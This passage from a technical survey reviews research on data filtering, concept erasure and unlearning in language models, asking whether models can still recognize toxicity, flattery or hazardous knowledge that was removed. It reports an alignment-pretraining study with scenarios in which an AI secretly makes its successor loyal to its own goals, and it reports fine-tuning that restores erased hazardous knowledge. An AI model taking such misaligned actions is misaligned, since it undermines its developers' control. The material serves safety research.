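Filters also remove text that isn't toxic. Perspective API marks some neutral text as toxic, and its scores reflect the norms of the people who labeled its training data. Word lists flag words regardless of context. According to Longpre et al.'s review of earlier work, Dodge et al. found in 2021 that filtered C4 contained little English from American minority communities or from countries such as India and Nigeria. The same year, Xu et al. and Welbl et al. reported that detoxification, including data filtering, made models worse at predicting text from underrepresented groups, such as writers of minority dialects.

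This kind of damage could also impair recognition. To tell whether a remark is an insult or a joke between friends, a model needs examples of both in the speaker's dialect. A filter that deletes the friendly uses of a word along with the hostile ones removes the contrast that the judgment depends on. The early studies measured prediction, not such judgments, so the effect on recognition is an inference.

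### Putting toxic text back

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to a fixed amount of clean text, rather than filtering toxic text out, so their results can't be due to lost data. They also proposed a reason why a rare concept should be hard to use.

A model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features can't all have directions at right angles to one another. Some have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of feature *i* by its entanglement:

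*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all other features *j*

Here *v*ᵢ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, so the dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. A feature's entanglement is the largest absolute value of the cosines between its direction and those of the other features. It is 0 when the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 when it is the same as another feature's direction or exactly opposite to it.

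If three features lie in a plane with their lines 60 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of cos 60°, or 0.5. If two lines are instead 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, the third feature has an entanglement of only 0.17, but the other two have 0.94. One feature can thus become more separate while the other two overlap more. If those two are toxicity and slang, harmless slang will raise the reading along the toxicity direction, and pushing the activations away from toxicity will also alter the model's representation of slang.

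Li and colleagues tested whether rarity causes crowding in a tiny transformer, the type of network that underlies language models. They generated its training data from three artificial sources that each produced four distinct sequences, which gave 12 features. The network had only four dimensions to represent them. For *N* features in *M* dimensions, the highest entanglement is at least √((*N* − *M*)/((*N* − 1)*M*)), which is 0.43 here. They then made one source rarer than the others, by varying amounts, and trained the network ten times on each mixture. The rare source's features were more entangled than the rest. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement fell toward the average for the other features, about 0.8.

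Because a four-dimensional network is very different from a language model, Li and colleagues next used Olmo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They trained it on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, varying 4chan's share of the text from 0% to 25%. They trained each version twice. As the share of 4chan grew, general knowledge changed little and detection of toxic statements in Toxigen improved steadily. Unlike Longpre and colleagues, they tested detection by prompting the model with four worked examples and a yes-or-no question. This is closer to ordinary use, but the score could also rise because the model's threshold for answering "yes" is better placed, even if it is no better at telling toxic statements from harmless ones.

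Their probes avoid this problem. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, to predict whether people had rated a statement as toxic. Average accuracy was slightly higher with 25% 4chan data than with none, by between 0.67 and 1.18 points (95% interval). The more useful change was that more heads reached high accuracy. The clean-data model still represented toxicity, as one would expect from the traces left in C4, but less distinctly. Li and colleagues didn't measure entanglement in Olmo itself, so the probe results are consistent with the proposed mechanism but don't confirm it.

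The clearest benefit came when they tried to make the models less toxic afterwards. They used a prompt asking for respectful language, direct preference optimization, and steering, which shifted the activations of the 30 selected heads away from toxicity while the model wrote. The table shows the toxicity of the models' continuations, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts.

| Treatment | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
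|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 |
| Preference optimization | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |

The model trained with 4chan data started out more toxic than the clean-data model but ended up less toxic under every treatment. Weak steering is the fairest comparison because it left both models about equally good at predicting ordinary web text. Strong steering did more harm to the 4chan model. Above 10% toxic data, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the clean-data model.

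### Missing subjects and missing behaviors

Filtering out technical knowledge had a different effect. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without dual-use biology. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons, but discarded many because models could guess the answers. Always choosing the longest of the four options gave 46% correct, compared with 25% for random guessing. On a version that showed no options and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer, the filtered models scored at chance. Filtering didn't reduce their general knowledge. Fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the missing material didn't fully restore the filtered knowledge, whereas fine-tuning restored it much sooner in models where it had been suppressed after training.

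These models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well with the relevant abstract in the prompt. The questions were designed to be trivial for a nonexpert who had read the abstract, so the result shows intact reading comprehension but is little evidence of expertise. Even so, a developer who wants a filtered model to recognize something could try describing it in the prompt. None of these experiments tested this approach on a behavior such as flattery.

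Rathi and Radford tested more directly whether a model can recognize material that was filtered out of its training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. One of their methods replaced individual medical words with a placeholder and kept the rest of each document. The largest models trained this way scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one answered that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria." Yet linear probes on the filtered models separated medical from nonmedical words almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew.

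The filtered models had much more trouble distinguishing topics within medicine. Probes struggled to tell words in neurology papers from words about infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models mainly distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text, which is enough to identify medicine as a whole but not to tell one unfamiliar specialty from another. It is also enough for some safety training. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions, the model that had seen placeholders refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. But the model filtered by dropping whole documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

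This explanation can reconcile the medical results with those on toxicity. Medical vocabulary is unfamiliar to a model trained without medical documents, but a model trained without toxic documents has still seen nearly all the words that toxic sentences use, in other contexts, so nothing marks the sentences as unfamiliar. Flattery should be even harder to distinguish by unfamiliarity, because every word of an undeserved compliment also occurs in deserved ones. The sentence "what an insightful essay" would be familiar even to a model that had seen only honest praise.

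O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, from propensities such as toxicity, which a model can show without special knowledge. They suspect that a model needs some understanding of harmful behavior to resist it only for propensities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors. But toxicity is almost the only behavior that anyone has studied closely in this way, and the toxicity experiments used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the assistants people use now. Filtering's effects could be stronger or weaker in larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering removed medical ability more effectively as the models grew, while their recognition of the subject recovered.

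### Descriptions of AI

A filter can also target what people write about AI. A model prompted to act as an AI assistant may draw on how its training data portray AI systems, and many of those portrayals show machines that deceive or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with 6.9-billion-parameter models. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's data. For two others, they kept the discussion and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the text, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

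They then presented thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers intend. In one, an AI designs its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own goals. Tice and colleagues had written synthetic documents about scenarios like those in the first column below, but none for the questions in the second column.

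| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of AI choosing badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of AI choosing well added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering out the bad examples helped, but adding good ones helped far more, even though the bad ones stayed in the data. Doing both worked about as well as adding the good examples alone. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned action, rejects it and explains why. Tice and colleagues think that a model trained without such material probably doesn't know the considerations involved. The advantage remained after post-training: when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered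 model without them.

The study measured which action each model chose, which is only indirect evidence of what it recognized. Guessing would produce 50% misaligned choices, so the unfiltered model's 45% could mean that it barely distinguished the two actions or that it had little preference between them. A model that avoids the misaligned action in 94% of unfamiliar scenarios must be able to tell the two apart, but it could be relying on tone, since the same AI model wrote both options in every question. Asking each model which action its developers would object to would help separate recognition from preference.

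After post-training, the model pretrained on extra examples of AI choosing badly also made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the effect Li and colleagues found with 4chan data, where a behavior is easier to train away when it is well represented in the pretraining data. But when the researchers added the examples at other stages of pretraining, the extra misalignment could persist.

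### Labeling and rewriting

If bad examples help a model to understand a behavior but also teach it to behave that way, developers can keep the examples and mark them as bad. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared five training methods that use scores of how acceptable a text is. The best overall was conditional training, in which the model learns to predict text given its score. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes the procedure, in which developers put a "good" marker before each sentence or line whose score reaches a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. They then ask the trained model for good text and prevent it from producing the bad marker. Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training satisfied human preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning, and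 that it maintained performance on other tasks.

Labeling has a further advantage in theory. A model that has learned how text differs after the two markers has the makings of a detector. To judge a sentence *x*, one can compare how probable the model finds it after each marker:

log *P*(*x* | bad) − log *P*(*x* | good)

A positive difference means that the sentence is more typical of bad text. Adding a constant for how common bad text is turns the difference into an estimate of the odds that the sentence came from bad text. A model trained only on good text can't be used this way, because it provides only one probability for the sentence. The published comparisons concern what labeled models write, so nobody has yet shown that these models recognize a behavior better than models trained on filtered data.

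There is good but uneven evidence that labeling toxic text in the pretraining data makes models generate less of it. Li and colleagues tested two labeling methods that Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed in 2023. One adds a numerical toxicity score to each text, and the other adds a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. Compared with training on clean data alone, the two methods lowered toxicity on the Toxigen prompts from 41.40 to 22.02 and 18.99, respectively, but on RealToxicityPrompts only from 31.15 to 28.32 and 30.09. Both also made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Adding 10% 4chan data and weakly steering the model away from toxicity lowered toxicity further on both sets of prompts, with less harm to ordinary text prediction.

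Rewriting changes the example itself. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to turn harmful web text into passages that explain the risks and supply missing context, producing more than 100 billion tokens. The new text retains much of the original information, but every sentence should be safe to read in isolation. A model trained on it would therefore read a good deal about abuse but see less of the abuse itself. That may be enough for the model to define a behavior, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that detecting it also benefits from seeing real examples, which labeling keeps and rewriting largely removes.

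Researchers disagree about how early such material has to appear. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models were generally safer when developers introduced it at the start of pretraining or after the first fifth. Its main test was whether the models still resisted harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents in the last tenth of training, or even the last hundredth. After post-training, models made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time with good examples throughout and 15.2% with them only at the very end. Adding the documents late takes much less compute to try, because developers can start with a model that has already learned from unfiltered text.

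## Erasing a concept from a model's internal representations

Unlike filtering, concept erasure starts with a model that has already learned the behavior. Because it targets the representation directly, it shows most clearly what else a model loses when a concept is removed. Most experiments so far have erased gender or grammatical categories, so the flattery example below is only an illustration.

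### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a method called iterative nullspace projection, which repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations *x*. Its weights form a direction *w*.
2. Subtract from every activation its component along that direction, which gives *x* − (*w* · *x*)*w* if *w* has length 1. The classifier now computes zero for every text.
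3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and continue until a new one does no better than always guessing the most common label.

One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each carry part of the information. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. Before any removal, a linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she," lowered its accuracy only to 80.7%, while removing ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%. After 35 rounds, accuracy was 49.3%.

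A small neural network trained on the same edited vectors still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy, so the method had hidden gender from linear classifiers but had not removed it. Another type of nonlinear classifier scored at chance, which shows that one probe's failure is weak evidence that a concept has been erased.

Each round of projection also removes a dimension that may carry other information. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single well-chosen projection gave similar protection against linear classifiers and did less to disturb the relations between other words.

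### A single projection with a guarantee

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what such a projection has to achieve. Let *X* be the activations and *Z* the label, 1 for flattering replies and 0 for fair ones. They proved that three conditions are equivalent:

- The covariance between *Z* and every coordinate of the activations is zero.
- Flattering and fair replies have the same average activations.
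- No linear classifier achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss function. These include the usual penalties for training classifiers.

The third condition follows from the second because, with a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's average point. So if both groups have the same average point, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than the best classifier that gives every text the same answer.

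LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear edit that meets these conditions while moving the activations by the smallest average squared distance:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average activation. *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* picks out the part that covaries with the label, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, an early language model. Iterative nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions and still left some of that information readable.

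To illustrate the edit, suppose a model has only two activations, both of which depend on a reply's length and on whether it flatters. The last column shows a simpler edit, an orthogonal projection that removes the difference between the group averages.

| Reply | Before | After LEACE | After right-angled projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, flattering | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| Short, flattering | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (0.2, −0.4) |
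| Long, fair | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| Short, fair | (−3, −2) | (−1, −1) | (0.2, −0.4) |
| Accuracy of the best line | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Before the edit, the first number is larger than the second for flattering replies and smaller for fair ones, so a straight line separates them. The group averages are (2, 1) and (−2, −1). For these four points, the LEACE formula subtracts (2, 1) multiplied by the first number minus the second. For the long flattering reply that difference is 1, so the reply moves from (3, 2) to (1, 1), where the long fair reply also ends up. Long and short replies stay as far apart as before. The right-angled projection also hides flattery, but it shrinks the distance between long and short replies to less than a third. It also moves the points by a larger average squared distance, the quantity LEACE minimizes (6.8, compared with 5 for LEACE).

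The guarantee does not rule out every way of detecting the concept. Suppose that two flattering replies lie at −3 and 3 on a line and two fair ones at −1 and 1. Both averages are 0, so LEACE would change nothing, yet distance from zero separates the groups perfectly. A single cutoff at 2 also classifies three of the four replies correctly, which the guarantee allows because it concerns expected loss rather than accuracy. He, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee holds for the data used to fit the edit, but not automatically for new data.

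Weakening a direction doesn't erase it, because a newly fitted linear probe can compensate for smaller activations with larger weights (*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, 2026).

### What the model could still recognize

When researchers erase a concept at one layer, a linear readout at that layer fails by construction. If they erased flattery just before the nearly linear step that computes the model's word scores, the average difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" would be the same for flattering and fair replies, so moving the threshold for a "yes" would help little. If they erased it earlier, the remaining layers could still recover it, because they are nonlinear and may use information the edit left behind.

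In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues tested this by removing part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT and probing the layers after it. When BERT could read the word, erasing its part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of later probes by only 6 to 13 percentage points. Presumably the later layers recovered the part of speech from the word itself. When the researchers hid the word, erasure at the second layer left later probes at 33% to 42% accuracy, close to the 32% expected from always guessing the same part of speech. A model might similarly rebuild the concept of flattery from the wording of a reply and the quality of the work it praises.

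To stop models from rebuilding an erased concept, Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, fitting each edit to the activations produced by the previous edits. They erased information about parts of speech and measured how well models predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). The erasure raised the score of LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, from 0.69 to 1.73, whereas erasing random directions made no difference. A model using only word frequencies would score 2.90, and Pythia 6.9B, another open model, did worse than that after the erasure. These results show that the models relied heavily on information about parts of speech, but Belrose and colleagues had not yet tried the method on narrower concepts.

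Newer methods also try to block nonlinear classifiers. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, trained one network to produce activations that are statistically independent of the concept, and a second to reconstruct the original activations from these and the concept label. The reconstruction forces the first network to keep everything except the concept. After erasure, classifiers could predict a person's gender from BERT's activations for a short biography only about 56% of the time, roughly chance, but could still predict the person's profession 74% of the time. With the best earlier method, they could predict profession 61% of the time when gender was equally well hidden. The new method's theoretical guarantee, however, assumes that the concept is independent of all the other information in the activations, which is unlikely to be true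 of gender and profession, or of flattery and warmth.

### Information that the model does not use

Erasure can also show whether a model needs information that a probe finds. Elazar and colleagues removed several grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After erasure | After random removal |
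|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes found phrase boundaries easily, but erasing that information did not hurt BERT's word predictions, so BERT was apparently not using it at that stage. Erasing part-of-speech information hurt predictions badly, especially for small grammatical words. In some sentences, BERT then replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say."

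Some of the damage probably came from the erasure method. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with LEACE, BERT's predictions changed only mildly until the eighth of its twelve layers, whereas iterative nullspace projection had done the most harm at the sixth layer.

### Editing the weights

The methods so far change activations while the model runs. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, edited the weights instead, so that the change is permanent. They focused on the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge. Each one outputs a weighted sum of vectors stored in its weights:

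output = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …

The text determines the amounts *a*, but the vectors *v* are fixed. A single vector may mix several concepts, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks vectors down into features from a large dictionary. They then proceeded in three steps:

1. For each feature, they computed which words it makes most and least likely. They kept the features whose words mostly concerned the target, such as Harry Potter or uranium, and checked the selection by hand.
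2. They found the stored vectors in which one of these features was strong compared with its maximum across all the vectors.
3. In those vectors, they set the feature to a negative value, rebuilt the vector and wrote it back into the model.

They erased 11 concepts and tested each with 50 open questions. They also asked about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter. They then fine-tuned the edited models on text about the erased concept that didn't contain the answers. If the models then answered correctly, the knowledge must still have been there. The table compares the method with RMU, which fine-tunes a model to change its internal states. All scores are percentages of the original model's score.

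| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge | Erased concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, precise erasure | 14.3% | 84.1% | 97.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 92.3% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, precise erasure | 7.7% | 87.6% | 99.4% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% | 93.2% |

In Llama, RMU and precise erasure looked almost equally good until the relearning test, when the model edited with RMU regained nearly all of its original performance. With ELM, another fine-tuning method, Llama regained all of it. Less returned after precise erasure, but still more than half. Precise erasure also depends on the dictionary containing a clean feature for the concept. It worked well for golf and baseball, which had such features, and less well for uranium, which did not.

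Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked only open questions about the erased concepts. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) added multiple-choice questions when it tested another method, EMBER, on 18 concepts. After erasure, Gemma 2 2B correctly answered 25.3% of the open questions and 49.4% of the multiple-choice questions. Lucky guesses explain some of that gap but probably not all of it, because pruned models could also often pick out answers that they no longer produced. These concepts are subjects that a model knows about, and nobody has shown that the same edits can remove a behavior such as flattery, which has no vocabulary of its own.

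### Why related concepts suffer too

Erasing one concept can damage another if their directions overlap. If the cosine of the angle between two directions is *ρ*, removing one with an orthogonal projection leaves 1 − *ρ*² of the other's squared length, which is 19% at *ρ* = 0.9. Li and colleagues' entanglement measures the same overlap. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) proved in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that an oblique projection can preserve the second direction completely, but only by amplifying some other activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − *ρ*²), about 2.3 in this example. If the two directions lie on the same line, no linear edit can remove one and keep the other.

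They demonstrated this in a tiny network that compressed 16 features into four dimensions. Two of the features, A and B, pointed in opposite directions. Erasing B with LEACE lowered the AUC for detecting B from 0.85 to 0.50, but more than doubled the error in reconstructing A.

Concepts can also suffer together because they tend to occur together in texts. Suppose that 90% of flattering replies are warm in tone, but only 40% of fair ones. Let *m*₁ be the average edited activation for warm replies and *m*₀ the average for cool ones. If an erasure hides flattery both among warm replies and among cool ones, the averages for flattering and fair replies still differ by

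(0.9 − 0.4)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

Hiding flattery across all replies as well requires this difference to be zero, so *m*₁ must equal *m*₀, and then no linear probe can detect warmth either. He and colleagues proved this result in general. An eraser like LEACE must therefore either remove warmth entirely or leave flattery detectable among replies of similar warmth. They confirmed the second outcome in chest X-rays, where classifiers could still detect a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis after LEACE.

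Ravfogel and colleagues erased information about dialect from a model that classified tweets as happy or sad, then measured how much accuracy it lost. When the two dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of sad ones in Standard American English, it fell from 84% to 67%. The original model had probably used dialect as a shortcut, which would explain some of the loss. But 67% is well below the 75% it reached after erasure with balanced data, so the erasure seems to have removed real information about sentiment too.

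### How far this applies to ordinary fine-tuning

LEACE guarantees that certain classifiers will fail to detect the erased concept, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only rewards certain outputs, so it can stop a behavior without changing the representation. When Samanta and colleagues kept their network's internal representation fixed and trained only its output to stop reporting B, A was unaffected. Restoring a single number, the output's bias, raised the AUC for detecting B from 0.50 to 0.82.

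When training could also change the internal weights, B's representation shrank until a linear probe could barely detect it. Training the other 15 outputs was enough to cause this, because B interfered with them. A nonlinear probe still detected B with an AUC of 0.72. In this small network, whether suppression preserved or weakened the representation depended on which weights the training changed.

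The length of fine-tuning matters as well. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (November 2026), Luo, Lee and colleagues trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in six interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three. The models soon stopped writing the other three, but could still interpret them in context and predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

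The two changes have different causes. The training data consistently push the model away from the missing expansions, so it quickly stops writing them. The representations decay later, as random variation between batches of data slowly accumulates in the weights. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, doubled the time until the models stopped writing the expansions but quadrupled the time until the representations decayed. Pulling the weights back toward their original values could prevent the decay altogether.

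Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in a small model that they trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before the hundredth update, but its representation of French deteriorated only after that. Until then, retraining on French immediately restored its ability to write the language. In larger models that write code, the pattern appeared only in some cases.

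These experiments support the expectation that training first changes what a model expresses, but they also show that the underlying knowledge can decay if training continues. Their fine-tuning data contained none of the suppressed material. Preference training differs because its rejected answers still contain the behavior, which might help preserve the representation.

Developers can also build erasure into preference training. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), one such method lowered the toxicity score of GPT-2 Small's continuations to 0.096, compared with 0.151 for direct preference optimization. These scores measure only what the model writes, so they don't show whether it can still recognize toxic text.

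## Unlearning a skill or a body of knowledge

Developers use unlearning to try to remove the knowledge itself, but they do this by training the model further. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, further training stopped a model from writing something long before it damaged the underlying representation. If unlearning changes only the model's answers, the model may still be able to recognize what it no longer produces.

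### Removing data and removing an ability

Unlearning methods usually start with a forget set, which contains text examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers use these sets for two different goals.

Suppose someone asks a company to delete their letters, which happen to be full of flattery, from a model's training data. The company then wants a model like one that never trained on those letters. Such a model would flatter as well as before, because thousands of other flattering texts remain in the data. Triantafillou and colleagues call this goal untraining. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the behavior itself, in which case the letters are only a sample of what has to go. If *A*(*D*) is the model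 that results from training on data *D*, *S* is the forget set, and *S*_full contains every example of the behavior in *D*, the two targets are:

untraining: *A*(*D* without *S*)

unlearning: *A*(*D* without *S*_full)

Training involves chance, so the same data produce slightly different weights each time, and the definitions compare probability distributions over weights. For untraining, the usual requirement is that for any set *R* of possible weights,

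Pr[retrained model in *R*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[edited model in *R*] + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged, for small ε and δ. Triantafillou and colleagues leave the exact measure of closeness open for unlearning.

Untraining and unlearning can require very different changes. If a model would have predicted the letters just as well without training on them, perfect untraining changes nothing, while unlearning flattery still requires a large change.

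By this definition, the ideal unlearned model is a perfectly filtered one. Longpre and colleagues' models, trained on heavily filtered text, could still learn to detect toxicity, though somewhat less well. Even perfect unlearning therefore needn't leave a model unable to recognize a behavior, though it might well make the model worse at recognizing it. Developers can't check a large language model against this ideal, because they rarely know which texts it learned a behavior from. The forget set may even consist of texts the model never trained on.

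### Three families of methods

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by lowering the log-probability of the forget set's answers given their prompts. The log-probability has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering it even after the answers have become extremely unlikely. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) describes such methods as unstable and broadly damaging.

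Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. Let *ρ* be the probability of the unwanted answer divided by its probability in the original model. In the form that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) use in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, the loss simplifies to

log(1 + *ρ*^β)

where β is a positive constant. The push against the answer is proportional to *ρ*^β/(1 + *ρ*^β). With β = 1, this factor is 0.5 at the start and only about 0.01 once the answer has become a hundred times less likely. The formula is what remains of direct preference optimization when there is a rejected answer and no preferred one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also count direct preference optimization as unlearning at settings where it makes harmful answers extremely improbable, so unlearning and preference training overlap.

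Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets the activations instead of the answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, together with a test of hazardous knowledge. For each token, RMU compares the activations *h* at one layer with a target:

- On the forget set, it minimizes ‖*h* − *c* · *u*‖², where *u* is a random vector and *c* sets its length.
- On the retain set, it minimizes ‖*h* − *h*₀‖², where *h*₀ is the original model's activation for the same token.

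If RMU training succeeded completely, every token of hazardous text would have the same activations at the layer it targets, so no classifier using those activations could distinguish one hazardous fact from another. A forum post, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, attributes part of RMU's effect to the noise it adds to the model's activations and part to a deeper change that keeps the knowledge inaccessible even after the noise is removed.

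ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), the method that Gandikota and colleagues propose, trains a model to write as if it lacked the concept. The original model supplies the target. Its prediction for a text changes depending on whether the prompt attributes the text to an expert or to a novice, and ELM uses the ratio:

*P*_target(*x*) ∝ *P*(*x*) · [*P*(*x* | novice) / *P*(*x* | expert)]^η

The constant η sets the strength. Suppose a model gives a technical term and a vague one a probability of 50% each. The technical term's probability is 80% with the expert prompt and 20% with the novice prompt. With η = 1, the target lowers the technical term to about 6% and raises the vague one to 94%. ELM trains the model toward these targets on the forget set and toward its own original predictions on the retain set. For smaller models, it adds a term that keeps the writing fluent.

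ELM depends on the original model's ability to recognize the concept. The same kind of comparison as ELM's ratio could turn a model trained on labeled good and bad text into a detector.

The table shows how often models answered multiple-choice questions correctly before and after unlearning. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Method | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge |
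|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% |

Preserving a model's general knowledge during unlearning depends heavily on the retain set. When Gandikota and colleagues left out the loss term that uses it, Zephyr's general-knowledge score fell to 23.6%, no better than guessing.

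### What remains in the activations

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tried to remove skills by training on random labels. They took 21 tasks with two possible answers each, including judging grammar, answering science questions and recognizing toxic statements. For each task, they first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on up to 1,000 correctly labeled examples. They then trained it on the same examples with an answer chosen at random, and tested it on new ones. They measured what was left in two ways:

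forget gap = accuracy after forgetting − 50%

forget ratio = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 50%)

A forget gap of 0, or a forget ratio of 1, means that the model is reduced to guessing.

After the model was trained to give random answers on a task, its accuracy on new questions fell to 50% for several tests of grammar, reading and logical entailment. It was still 86% on an easy set of science questions, where the model had learned to answer randomly only on the questions used in training. The results depended more on the task being tested than on the task the model was trained to forget. Training on random answers to science questions left the model accurate on other science questions but reduced it to guessing on entailment. A task's difficulty did not affect how easily it could be removed. Forgetting spread better on tasks where the model had been less confident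 and where its activations varied less from one question to the next.

The toxicity task is the most relevant because its training targeted recognition directly. After training on random labels, the model still judged 77% of new statements correctly. Random labels apply only weak pressure, since half of them are right, but training on reversed labels produced a similar pattern across tasks. If so much recognition remains after training against it, even more may well remain after training that only discourages toxic writing.

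Much of the information survived even where the answers had become random. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas fitted linear probes to the activations five layers from the end to predict whether a proposed answer was correct. The probes worked about as well after forgetting as before, as one would expect if the readout had been damaged.

By contrast, Li, Pan and colleagues report that linear probes couldn't recover the hazardous knowledge from their models after unlearning with RMU. Gandikota and colleagues ran a similar test on Zephyr and found probe accuracy close to chance in every layer after both RMU and ELM. Probes recovered more knowledge after a third method, RepNoise, especially about cybersecurity.

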